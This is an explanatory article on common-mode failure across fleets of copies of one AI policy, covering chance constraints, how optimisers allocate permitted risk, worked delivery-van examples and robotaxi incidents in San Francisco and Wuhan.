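# Common-mode failure when many copies of one AI policy take risks in the same scenarios

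## What a failure limit for each copy does and does not promise

In reliability engineering, a common-mode failure occurs when several pieces of equipment break down in the same way because of a single cause, often after engineers had counted on them to break down separately. The same thing can happen to AI systems, because a developer can run copies of one system in thousands of places at once. If one copy fails in some situation, other copies that meet the same situation will tend to fail too.

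According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a small number of AI models, mostly from the US and China, underpin applications in health care, finance and education, and a fault in one model can reach every application that depends on it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that many AI agents are likely to run on similar models because only well-resourced developers can afford to build a cutting-edge one. But most of the safety guarantees that researchers have worked out cover one system at a time. What such a guarantee implies for a thousand copies has to be worked out separately, largely by arithmetic.

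### Policies, copies and scenarios

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions from what it observes. Engineers may write the rule by hand or train a neural network to supply it. Mathematically, a policy is a function that takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability for each possible next action, so it may include some randomness. A copy is one running deployment of a policy, and a fleet is all the copies of that policy operating over the same period. For example, if 1,000 driverless delivery vans in one region all run the same driving software, each van runs one copy of the policy, and the 1,000 copies make up the fleet.

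The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety glossary defines failure as the loss of the ability to function within acceptance criteria. By that definition, a backup pump that no longer works has failed even if nobody needs it yet. For a policy, counting events is more convenient. A van fails on a given day if it breaks its safety requirement at any time that day, say by hitting something. A software flaw that nothing triggers that day does not count as a failure, even though all 1,000 vans carry it.

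The word "scenario" describes which circumstances bring out a flaw and for how many vans. A shared scenario is a set of circumstances that reaches many copies in the same period, such as a regional power cut that puts out the traffic lights. A private scenario arises for each copy separately, as when a pedestrian steps out in front of one van. The two differ only in how many copies they reach, and a private scenario can be the rarer or the more dangerous. They can also occur together, as when a pedestrian steps out at one dark junction but not at another during the power cut.

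### Capping the probability of failure

The usual way to limit a risk that nobody can remove entirely is to cap its probability. In optimisation such a cap is a chance constraint, and the first one dates from 1958. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, write it as

P( f(x, ξ) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − ε

where x is the decision, ξ stands for everything uncertain, and f(x, ξ) ≤ 0 means that the outcome is acceptable. If the decision is a choice of policy, the constraint becomes P(failure) ≤ ε. The number ε is the permitted failure probability, and the aim is to find the policy that performs best among those that stay within it. The constraint allows failures as long as they are rare enough, and it takes no account of how bad each one is. It also presupposes a fixed probability distribution for ξ. If power cuts become more frequent, a policy that met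 the limit may stop meeting it.

Safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error under safety limits, has commonly limited the expected cost of a run. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) points out that this does not control the probability of rare, very costly runs. An average cost of 1 per run could mean a cost of 1 every time, or a cost of 0 on 999 runs and 1,000 on the last. The paper therefore constrains the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a budget.

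Geng and Xie distinguish two ways to constrain several requirements. Individual chance constraints give each requirement its own permitted probability of failure, while a joint chance constraint requires all of them to hold at once with probability at least 1 − ε. Limiting each van separately imposes 1,000 individual constraints and no joint one.

### What a verifier's bound covers

Someone has to show that a policy meets its limit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes an ambitious family of approaches for doing this, called guaranteed-safe AI, which share three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check whether the policy meets the specification, and produces a guarantee that outsiders can audit. Testers may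 miss serious failures, which is the case against relying on tests alone. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 by the strength of their guarantees. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and level 9 is a sound bound, a number that the true probability of failure cannot exceed. The bound is sound only relative to the world model, so if the modellers left out power cuts, it is guaranteed only when there are no power cuts. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists work of this kind as a priority, but *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) calls it an open question whether and how anyone can carry out the programme.

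A failure probability must also specify what it covers, such as one action or a whole episode. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of harm from one proposed action in one context, so that a guardrail can reject the action if the bound is too high. A limit on each action can still allow a high risk over many actions. If each of 25 actions carries a 0.1 probability of fatal harm, the probability of death over the whole episode is about 0.93. Bengio and colleagues also simulated a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options and a reward that is too large triggers an explosion. With the threshold at 0.1 per action, the agent often died even when the guardrail used the true probabilities of harm.

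Other researchers limit the probability of failure over one system's whole run. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) requires a system's state to stay within its safe set for all time with probability at least 1 − ε. This constraint applies jointly to every moment of one trajectory, but does not extend to a second system. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) bound the probability that a tool-using agent breaks a security rule, however the uncertain facts within the run depend on one another. In one of their examples, two messages have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of containing sensitive information. A monitor that compares each with a threshold of 0.5 passes both, yet the probability that at least one is sensitive could be as high as 0.70. The bound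 accounts for dependence within one agent's run, but does not cover whether a thousand agents leak data on the same afternoon because they all use the same faulty detector.

The formal definition of guaranteed-safe AI likewise takes one policy and one world model, though that model can contain all 1,000 vans. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode risk criteria for society, and they mention the societal risk curve, which gives the yearly frequency of harmful events of different magnitudes. But a bound for each van is not itself a bound for the fleet, so somebody has to put the other 999 vans into the model and a requirement about all 1,000 into the specification.

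### Two fleets that meet the same limit

Suppose the fleet has N = 1,000 copies, each with a permitted failure probability of ε = 1 in 1,000 per day. Suppose also that each copy uses its whole allowance, so any given van fails on average one day in 1,000. Let K be the number of vans that fail on a given day.

In one version of the fleet, every failure comes from a private scenario and the failures are independent, so K follows a binomial distribution. The probability that no van fails is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, and the probability that at least one fails is about 0.63. The probability of ten or more failures on the same day is about 1 in 10 million, so an operator could expect to wait more than 25,000 years for such a day.

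Now suppose that the policy fails only in one shared scenario, which occurs on one day in 1,000 and makes every van fail. Each van still fails on one day in 1,000, so this fleet also meets the limit. But K is 1,000 on those days and 0 on all others. "At least one failure", "at least ten" and "all 1,000" are therefore the same event, which happens about once every three years.

| On a given day | Failures independent | All copies fail together |
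|---|---|---|
| Probability that a given copy fails | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Mean number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of at least 1 failure | about 0.63 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Probability of at least 10 failures | about 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Probability that all 1,000 fail | 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

The means agree because the expected number of failures is the sum of the copies' individual failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. If every copy has the same failure probability, limiting that probability to ε is therefore equivalent to limiting the fleet's average number of failures to Nε. Lu and Yi's objection to expected-cost limits also applies to the fleet, because a chance constraint on each van is an expected-value constraint on the fleet. It does not determine the joint distribution of failures, including how likely several vans are to fail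 together.

Which fleet is safer depends on how many crashes a city can handle in a day. If it can handle one but not a thousand, it should much prefer the fleet whose copies fail independently, because days with ten or more crashes are over 9,000 times as likely in the fleet that fails together. If even one crash is a disaster, it should prefer the fleet that fails together, which has no crashes on 999 days in every 1,000.

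A test that measures only how often a single van fails cannot tell the two fleets apart, however long it lasts. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) makes a related point about language-model agents in financial markets: evaluators normally compare a single deployment with a baseline, but the safety of the whole system also depends on how the deployed models behave together. Even watching the entire fleet for a year may not be enough to tell which kind it is. If the days are independent, the fleet that fails together has a probability of about 0.69 of getting through the year without a failure.

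The contrast grows as vans are added. Among 100,000 independent copies, about 100 fail on an average day, with a standard deviation of only 10, so the share of the fleet that fails stays close to 0.1 per cent. In the fleet that fails together, the share is either zero or 100 per cent at any size. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), economists in the US Federal Reserve system, give a more general result in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* for AI agents that share a foundation model (a large model that developers adapt to many uses). Because the shared model is a common exposure, the average loss in the worst cases stays above a floor however large the fleet grows. They use illustrative numbers and leave calibration to real deployments as an open problem, so their result establishes that the floor exists under their assumptions, but not how high it is for any actual fleet. Real fleets have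 both private and shared failures, and most will fall between the two fleets in the table.

### Common-mode failure

In a fleet, a common-mode failure is the failure of several copies in the same period from one shared cause. The standard definitions for equipment are slightly more precise. The IAEA uses "common cause failure" for any failures of two or more items that come from a single event or cause, and "common mode failure" only when the items also fail in the same manner. If a power cut leads the vans to misjudge dark junctions and also jams the depot gates, the whole episode is a common cause failure, and the vans' part in it is a common mode failure. The narrower term suits copies of one policy because they run the same software and so tend to go wrong in the same way, even when they are far apart.

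The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) describes common cause failures as failures of items "which would otherwise be considered independent of one another", and notes that they make redundancy less effective. Engineers duplicate a part so that the system survives unless both parts fail. If each part fails with probability 1 in 1,000, the probability of losing both is 1 in a million when the failures are independent, but 1 in 1,000 when they always share a single cause. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this reasoning to ten safety techniques used together, where highly correlated failures would make a catastrophe much more likely. In a fleet of vans, each failure does its own harm because the vans do not back one another up. Dependence can therefore lower the chance of at least one failure while raising the chance of a great many.

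A common-mode failure differs from a failure that spreads from one copy to another, as may happen when a stalled van blocks a street and strands the vans behind it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) classes the second kind as propagation through dependencies and adds that correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade. The IAEA draws the line less strictly and counts an unintended cascading effect among the possible causes of a common cause failure. The distinction is worth keeping for identical copies because they can fail together without any contact, if they all meet the same scenario and the policy handles it badly. Optimisation makes such weaknesses likely, since the most efficient way to use a permitted failure probability is to accept failure in the rare scenarios where guarding against it would reduce performance most, and every copy inherits the same choice.

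## Find out where an optimised policy takes its permitted risk

A cap on failure probability limits the total chance of failure but doesn't specify which failures to permit. The optimiser, the algorithm that searches for the best policy within the cap, selects them. It compares how much each precaution would reduce performance with how much of the permitted failure probability the policy would use by skipping it.

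### Gain per unit of probability

Suppose engineers divide everything that can happen to a van in a day into numbered scenarios. Scenario i has probability pᵢ, and leaving out the precaution against it gains gᵢ, in money or time, averaged over all days. Let zᵢ be 1 if the policy leaves the precaution out, and so fails whenever the scenario occurs, and 0 otherwise. If the gains simply add up, the optimiser has to

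maximise Σ gᵢzᵢ subject to Σ pᵢzᵢ ≤ ε.

Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2021) write the cap this way in *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* and identify it as a knapsack constraint. The name comes from the problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag that can carry only a limited weight. Here, the permitted failure probability is the bag's capacity, and each scenario's probability is its weight.

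The natural way to choose where to take the permitted risk is to rank scenarios by gᵢ/pᵢ, the gain for each failure accepted, and leave out precautions in the highest-ranked scenarios first until the total risk reaches the cap. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) illustrates the idea with a racing car whose probability of hitting a wall must stay below 0.1 per cent. A good driver goes close to the wall at the corner, where this saves time, and keeps a wide margin on the straight, where going close would save none.

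Ranking by ratio can miss the best combination when single scenarios take up much of the allowance. Suppose the cap is 10 in 10,000. Scenario A has probability 6 in 10,000 and gains 66, while B and C each have probability 5 in 10,000 and gain 50. Ranking picks A first because it has the best ratio, which leaves no room for B or C, so the total gain is 66. B and C together would have gained 100. An exact solver finds the better combination, but ranking does almost as well when every scenario is small relative to the cap.

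A hedging problem in finance has the same structure. An investor who cannot afford to cover a liability in every outcome must choose which outcomes to leave uncovered. The lecture notes *Portfolio management under risk contraints* (2013) reduce this problem to the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics. The solution ranks outcomes by a ratio and covers those on one side of a threshold, choosing at random only for outcomes exactly on the threshold.

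Arief, Akarma and Irfan (2026) measured how a simulated warehouse robot used its permitted risk in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation*. The robot could drive through a zone where people pick goods or take a longer way round. With no cap on risk, 30.7 per cent of runs ended in contact. A cap of 30 per cent lowered the rate to 26.8 per cent, and a cap of 2 per cent lowered it to 1.1 per cent, while the average cost of a run rose from 22.41 to 33.99. The robot took its risk in the picking zone because avoiding the zone added so much to the cost of a run.

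Every copy of a policy has the same values of zᵢ, so every copy accepts failure in the same scenarios. Copies fail at the same time only if an accepted scenario also reaches many of them at once. If a hundred warehouse robots all cross the picking zone but each meets a different person at a different moment, their contacts will be scattered over the year. The optimiser has no information about whether a scenario is shared, because pᵢ is only the probability that one given van meets scenario i. If the policy accepts failure only in scenario i, the probability that two given vans both fail on the same day is pᵢ² when the scenario arises for each van independently, and pᵢ when it reaches all vans together. This joint probability does not appear in the objective or the constraint, so the optimiser would return the same policy whichever scenarios were shared.

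### A choice between 100 and 105

In this invented example, the fleet of 1,000 vans has a permitted failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per day, and only two scenarios are dangerous. One is a private hazard that each van meets independently with probability 1 in 1,000 per day. The other is a regional event that has the same daily probability but reaches every van. A van that meets either one without the right precaution fails. Over 1,000 days, omitting the precaution against the private hazard saves an average of 100 euros per van, and omitting the one against the regional event saves 105 euros.

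| Precaution omitted | Saving per van over 1,000 days | Probability that a given van fails in a day | Within the cap? | Probability that at least 10 vans fail in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Private hazard | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | Yes | about 1 in 10 million |
| Regional event | 105 | 1 in 1,000 | Yes | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both | 205 | about 2 in 1,000 | No | about 1 in 1,000 |

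The cap allows one omission, and the optimiser selects the regional event because 105 is more than 100. A verifier would certify either policy with the same bound of 1 in 1,000 per van. But accepting the regional event makes the vans all fail together, instead of independently as they would have if the policy had accepted the private hazard.

The extra 5 euros per van comes to 5,000 euros for the fleet over 1,000 days. To save that much, the optimiser has replaced an average of 1,000 failures spread over nearly three years with the same average number all falling on the same day. If a slight shift in prices changed the savings to 105 euros for the private hazard and 100 for the regional event, the optimiser would make the opposite choice, and the certificate would again stay the same.

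### When the argument applies

The argument assumes that the copies share an objective and the same information, that the cap binds, and that the policy chooses deterministically. Copies of one policy normally share an objective, unless an operator tunes them separately for each district. But they only need to rank scenarios the same way, which agents with quite different objectives can do.

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, prove a result of this kind for investors who must keep the probability of a large loss to at most α. Their investors can buy insurance against any state of the market at a known price. When the cap binds, each investor leaves uninsured the states that are most expensive to insure per unit of probability, up to a total probability of exactly α. Which states these are depends on α and market prices, not on the investor's wealth or taste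 for risk. Investors with the same α therefore accept losses in the same states without coordinating. Because the cap limits only how often large losses happen, those losses are also bigger than they would be without it.

Differences in information do more to make copies act differently. If half the vans receive a warning of the power cut and park, only the other half are exposed to it. Local conditions can also change which risks are most worth taking. Vans in a district without traffic lights gain little from ignoring a power cut, so a policy that takes the district into account may use their risk allowance on a different scenario.

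The cap binds when the best policy without a cap would exceed it. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that every optimal policy then uses its whole budget. If a policy left some budget unused, giving it a small chance of following the uncapped policy instead would raise its average performance and still keep it within budget, so it could not have been optimal. Their budget limits an expected cost, but the same reasoning works for a failure probability if the choice between the two policies can be made at random at the start of each run.

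Trained policies do not always reach the optimum. In the one navigation task that Fan and colleagues tested, two existing training methods settled well below the risk limit, and only the new method, which was designed to seek the limit, stayed close to it. Researchers generally treat unused risk as a fault to remove. Geng and Xie call a solution conservative if its failure probability is far below ε, and *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) lets the controller choose how to divide its risk because a fixed division gives up too much performance. Policies should therefore move closer to their limits as training methods improve. Staying below the limit does reduce the total probability of failure, but it does not spread the remaining failures among different scenarios. Even a policy that would meet the limit without being constrained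 by it fails in scenarios where caution would lower its objective overall, and those scenarios are the same for every copy.

A policy that chooses at random may accept a scenario on some runs and guard against it on others. In the warehouse, no single route had a contact rate near 15 per cent, so at intermediate caps a mixture of two routes had a lower cost than the best deterministic policy (25.49 against 29.35). If each copy makes its own random choice, some may survive a shared scenario in which others fail, but the copies still match if the developer draws once and installs the result everywhere. An optimised policy would randomise little anyway, because the Neyman–Pearson solution is random only at the threshold. In the two-scenario example it would not randomise at all, because the regional event uses up the whole allowance.

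### When shared scenarios rank higher

Nothing so far implies that optimisers generally prefer shared scenarios. In the example, the optimiser chose the regional event because its saving was 5 euros higher. Whether shared scenarios tend to have the higher ratio depends on how much caution costs, which depends largely on whether a van can recognise the scenario in time.

If the policy can recognise the scenario, it takes the precaution only on the days when the scenario occurs. Let caution cost cᵢ on such a day. Then gᵢ = pᵢcᵢ, and the ratio gᵢ/pᵢ is cᵢ, however rare the scenario is. During a power cut the only safe response may be to park, which could cost a van 400 euros of work. Braking for a visible pedestrian delays the van by a few seconds. On these figures the optimiser would accept failure in the power cut long before it accepted hitting the pedestrian. Shared scenarios are therefore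 likely to rank high when caution means stopping all work.

If the van cannot recognise the scenario in time, it has to take the precaution every day. Suppose a pedestrian hidden behind a parked lorry steps out on one day in 1,000, and slowing down past every parked lorry costs 1 euro a day. Dividing the daily cost by the probability gives 1,000 euros, so this private hazard ranks above the power cut at 400. Shared scenarios also rank lower when a forecast makes caution cheap, or when customers have stayed at home and there is little work to lose.

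Prices in financial markets can also lead investors to take the same risks. In Basak and Shapiro's model, it is most expensive to insure against states in which the whole market has fallen, so investors whose probability of loss is capped leave those states uninsured. Their losses are therefore concentrated in general downturns.

Iannotta, Pennacchi and Santos (2018), in *Ratings-Based Regulation and Systematic Risk Incentives*, find a similar pattern among banks. Regulators set the capital a bank must hold partly by the credit ratings of its loans and bonds. Those ratings mainly reflect expected losses from default and don't fully separate defaults in a downturn from other defaults. Among 3,924 bonds, those more exposed to downturns paid higher yields than others with the same rating. One standard deviation more exposure added 14.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to the yield,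 nearly as much as a rating one notch worse. A bank could thus earn more at the same rating by taking on more shared risk. Among 165 US banks, those with less capital tended to choose syndicated loans with more of this shared risk. In the paper's model, banks have this incentive even without hope of a government bailout, but not if they would lose valuable future business by failing.

A credit rating is much like a certificate for one van, and the banks' choices are the nearest thing to field evidence for the selection argument. But the yields are higher because investors demand extra return for assets that lose value in a downturn. A delivery van earns nothing extra for failing on the same day as the others, so the evidence supports the mechanism but doesn't show that fleets will tend to take their risks in shared scenarios.

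Scarce data may lead an optimised policy to take its permitted risk in events that affect many vans at once. In a year, 1,000 vans provide 365,000 van-days of evidence about a hazard that affects vans independently, but only 365 days of evidence about a regional event. If the event occurs on one day in 1,000, the year's records will probably contain no example of it. An optimiser working from those records alone would treat failure in that event as using none of the risk allowance, and would leave out the precaution against it for even a tiny gain.

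### Audit the accepted failures

Engineers can find out where a policy takes its risk by first listing the scenarios in which it accepts failure. Some optimisation methods produce this list directly. In the knapsack formulation, it consists of the scenarios with zᵢ = 1. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) describes a method that discards some sampled scenarios to improve performance, and a record of the discards serves the same purpose. A neural network provides no such list, so engineers have to run the policy through simulated days and examine the failures. If the failure probability is 1 in 1,000 per day, they should have about 100 failures to sort after 100,000 simulated days.

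The next step is to class each scenario as shared or private. A scenario is shared if learning that one van has met it today raises the probability that another van meets it today. Otherwise it is private. Mixed cases, such as a pedestrian stepping out at a junction left dark by a power cut, belong in the shared class, with a note that only some vans will fail.

Finally, add up the probabilities in each class. An audit of the van policy might look like this, again with illustrative figures:

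| Scenario in which the policy accepts failure | Class | Probability per van per day |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a parked lorry | Private | 3 in 10,000 |
| Load falls from the vehicle ahead | Private | 1 in 10,000 |
| Power cut puts out the traffic lights | Shared | 4 in 10,000 |
| Sudden ice across the region | Shared | 2 in 10,000 |

The total is 10 in 10,000, exactly the permitted 1 in 1,000. The private class accounts for 4 in 10,000 and the shared class for 6 in 10,000, so if both shared scenarios reach every van, the whole fleet will fail together about once every four and a half years. If scenarios can coincide, each simulated failure should count towards only one of them, or the classes will add up to more than the true total. Unexplained failures belong on a separate line, since putting them in the private class would assume they are independent.

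It also helps to record the gain beside each probability and to include the scenarios that narrowly missed the list. In the two-scenario example, this would show that accepting the private hazard instead of the regional event costs only 5 euros per van over 1,000 days.

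## List the scenarios that reach many copies at once

An audit can class a scenario as shared only if the scenario is on the list. Simulating one van at a time will miss some scenarios, because some failures appear only when many vans do the same thing together. Engineers therefore have to search separately for whatever the copies have in common. Robotaxi fleets are the best cases to learn from, since several have had failures that involved many cars.

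### Four things that copies share

Copies of a policy can share an environment, an input, a release or setting, and support. You can find the scenarios that reach many copies at once by asking one question about each of these.

| What the copies share | Question to ask | Examples for robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | What could change around many copies in the same period? | Power cut, flood, earthquake |
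| Input | Which data do many copies receive from one source? | Map, weather warning, list of road closures |
| Release or setting | Which software, thresholds and rules do they all run? | Driving software, rule for requesting help |
| Support | What do they all depend on while they operate? | Mobile network, servers, remote staff, recovery crews |

Scenarios in the environment are the easiest to find because many are already in utilities' records of power cuts and city emergency planners' lists of disasters. Those involving support are the easiest to overlook, since testing one copy puts little load on it. One event can also involve several rows of the table, as a power cut in San Francisco did.

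### From a cautious rule to blocked streets

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, told the state regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. This mostly worked. Waymo reported a few days later, in the blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

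The trouble came from a cautious rule under which a car at some dark signals sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then waits for the reply. Waymo adopted this rule early in its deployment and found that it worked in smaller outages. On 20 December it caused few problems for the first few hours, but from about 5 p.m. there were far more requests than usual, and replies slowed down. Some cars stood at dark junctions until an answer came, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. At a city hearing in March 2026, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's Chinmay Jain attributed the delays to the scale of the blackout combined with the system's caution at dark signals.

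Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. Some cars must have stopped more than once, and Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Even if all of them happened at dark signals, more than three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings involved no stop that long. In over 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve the car.

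Those stops obstructed the emergency services. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of fire crews and public transport. The agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was higher because its staff had more urgent work than reporting them. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, compared with a daily average of 507, so the city had little capacity to spare when the cars blocked its streets.

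Cars already stuck at junctions when the service was suspended stayed there until someone answered or moved them, so most of the reports came after the suspension, between 6 and 8 p.m. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. In that case staff may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the support system treats each car as independent. He also suggests that a poor method of queuing and assigning requests could make delays compound beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He wrote most of this before Waymo had explained the backlog and labels it speculation.

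Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes experts who at first thought the cars had lost their mobile connection to remote staff. Waymo's later account describes slow replies instead. Both explanations belong in the same row of the table, but a fleet operator should list them separately because a car may react differently to each. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries in the United States, told Senator Edward Markey that if a lorry's request goes unanswered for any reason, the lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can find a place to park if they lose contact altogether, but in San Francisco the connection apparently held while the answers came late, and some cars waited in the junction.

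Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and apparently no software failure in the cars. It is reasonable to say that any single car has no software failure. It stops at a dark signal, sends a request, gets an answer within seconds and drives on, so a test with one car would pass. The behaviour became dangerous when hundreds of cars did it on the same evening and overloaded the support. Stopping to ask for help is a precaution, so a list of shared scenarios should include the precautions a policy takes as well as those it leaves out.

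### Why support sized for scattered requests fails

As an illustration, suppose the 1,000 delivery vans share 20 remote staff, who take 30 seconds on average to answer a request. Together they can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each van drives for 50 minutes between requests, so the fleet sends about 20 requests a minute and half the staff are free on average. If requests arrive at random and answer times follow an exponential distribution, as such models usually assume, only about 1 request in 270 has to wait, and those that do wait about three seconds on average.

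Now a power cut darkens every signal in the region. Each van reaches a dark junction after five minutes of driving and cannot cross until a staff member answers its request. With no delays, the fleet would send about 180 requests a minute, but the staff can still answer only 40. So 40 vans set off each minute and drive for five minutes, which means 200 are moving at any time. The other 800 are stopped at junctions, where each waits nearly 20 minutes for a staff member to take its request.

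| Illustrative fleet of 1,000 vans | Ordinary day | Region-wide power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time between requests | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Requests per minute if nobody had to wait | about 20 | about 180 |
| Answers per minute the staff can give | 40 | 40 |
| Vans standing still for an answer | about 10 | about 800 |
| Average wait before somebody takes the request | well under a second | about 20 minutes |

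If N vans each drive for t minutes between requests and the staff can give μ answers a minute, no more than μt vans can be moving on average, so at least N − μt must be standing still. On the ordinary day μt is 2,000, more than the whole fleet, so the limit has no effect. In the power cut μt falls to 200. Starting from normal traffic, nearly 700 vans would be standing still within ten minutes.

A smaller power cut would give little warning of this. If only 100 vans met dark signals, the whole fleet would send about 36 requests a minute, just within the staff's capacity, and the average wait would be under ten seconds. Once about 125 vans are affected, requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. This would explain how a rule could work in several small outages but fail in a large one, and why trouble could start hours into an outage.

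The ratio of staff to vehicles in the example is close to a real one. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time as of February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. But Waymo has not published how often its cars send requests or how long replies took during the blackout, so nobody outside the company can calculate its queue. In the example, every van also waits for an answer at every junction. In its reply to Senator Markey, Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers them, which would make the real backlog much smaller than 80 per cent of the fleet.

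Waymo also told the senator that it bases staffing on request rates by city and time of day, and on projected trips and mileage. Such a forecast covers ordinary variation well because one car's busy moments tend to coincide with another's quiet ones. It covers a blackout only if the planners include one, because the average for a Saturday evening contains almost no information about an evening when every car in a district needs help at the same junctions.

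### A stoppage in Wuhan with no published cause

The cars in Wuhan seem to have stopped much more abruptly. Robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, began halting on main roads and elevated expressways at 20:57 on 31 March 2026, according to city traffic police quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Reuters (2026) reports that a traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles that had run into the back of stationary robotaxis. China then suspended new robotaxi licences, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

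The police gave a preliminary cause of "system failure", which could fit almost any row of the table. Passengers heard it was a network fault. In July a commentary on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), stated without giving a source that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and followed a rule to stop where they were. If so, the failure belongs under common support, with the stopping rule as a common setting. In early September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the service had restarted in some suburban districts but that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause.

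The cars that kept going could help identify the cause. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that the Wuhan fleet had over 1,000 vehicles in late 2024, so the stoppage may have affected only a tenth of it, although the number on the road that evening is unknown. An investigator with Baidu's records would look for something that only the stopped cars shared, such as a software version, a server or a mobile network. Until someone has done this, the incident belongs on the list as a shared scenario of unknown cause. Blaming the network because that sounds plausible could leave a faulty software release unexamined.

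### A shared defect needs a shared trigger

A defect shared by every copy can cause failures one at a time or all at once, depending on what triggers it. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator (NHTSA), the software sometimes failed to recognise a zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo estimated that all the recalled cars had the defect.

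Even so, the report lists only 13 entries into such zones: one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. On the worst day, the defect appeared in 7 of 3,871 cars, or about 0.2 per cent. The other cars ran the same software but either encountered no closures or handled them correctly.

The entries were rare but clustered. If 13 independent entries had fallen at random over just ten days of freeway driving, the chance of their occupying three days or fewer would be about 2 in 100,000. Most likely, a handful of cars entered one set of roadworks, or several sets on the same night. The report does not establish whether the seven cars on 18 May met the same closure, and it refers to other events without dates, so the clustering may be weaker than these figures suggest. Still, a work zone seems to be a shared scenario that can reach several cars on one road but not a fleet spread over several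 cities.

For a given trigger, the average number of failures is mdq, where m is the number of copies that meet the trigger in the period, d is the fraction of those copies that have the defect, and q is the probability that a copy with the defect fails when it meets the trigger. For copies of one policy, d is normally 1, so whether failures happen one at a time or in the hundreds depends mostly on m.

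| | Few copies meet the trigger in the period | Many copies meet it in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| One copy has the defect, such as a loose sensor | At most one failure | At most one failure |
| Every copy has the defect | Scattered failures or small clusters | Common-mode failure on a large scale |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an earlier Waymo recall of cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. A construction zone affects one stretch of road, while a storm can flood roads all over a city within an hour. The flooding defect should rank higher on a list of shared scenarios because so many cars could meet it together, even though an engineer going by past incidents alone might give the two defects the same priority.

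None of the company filings or news reports on these incidents indicates that Waymo or Baidu optimised its policy under an explicit cap on failure probability. Waymo describes its confirmation rule as a precaution, not a risk it had chosen to accept. The incidents are therefore good evidence of how failures come to coincide, but they do not test whether an optimiser with a cap would take its permitted risk in shared scenarios.

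### Record the reach and follow the response

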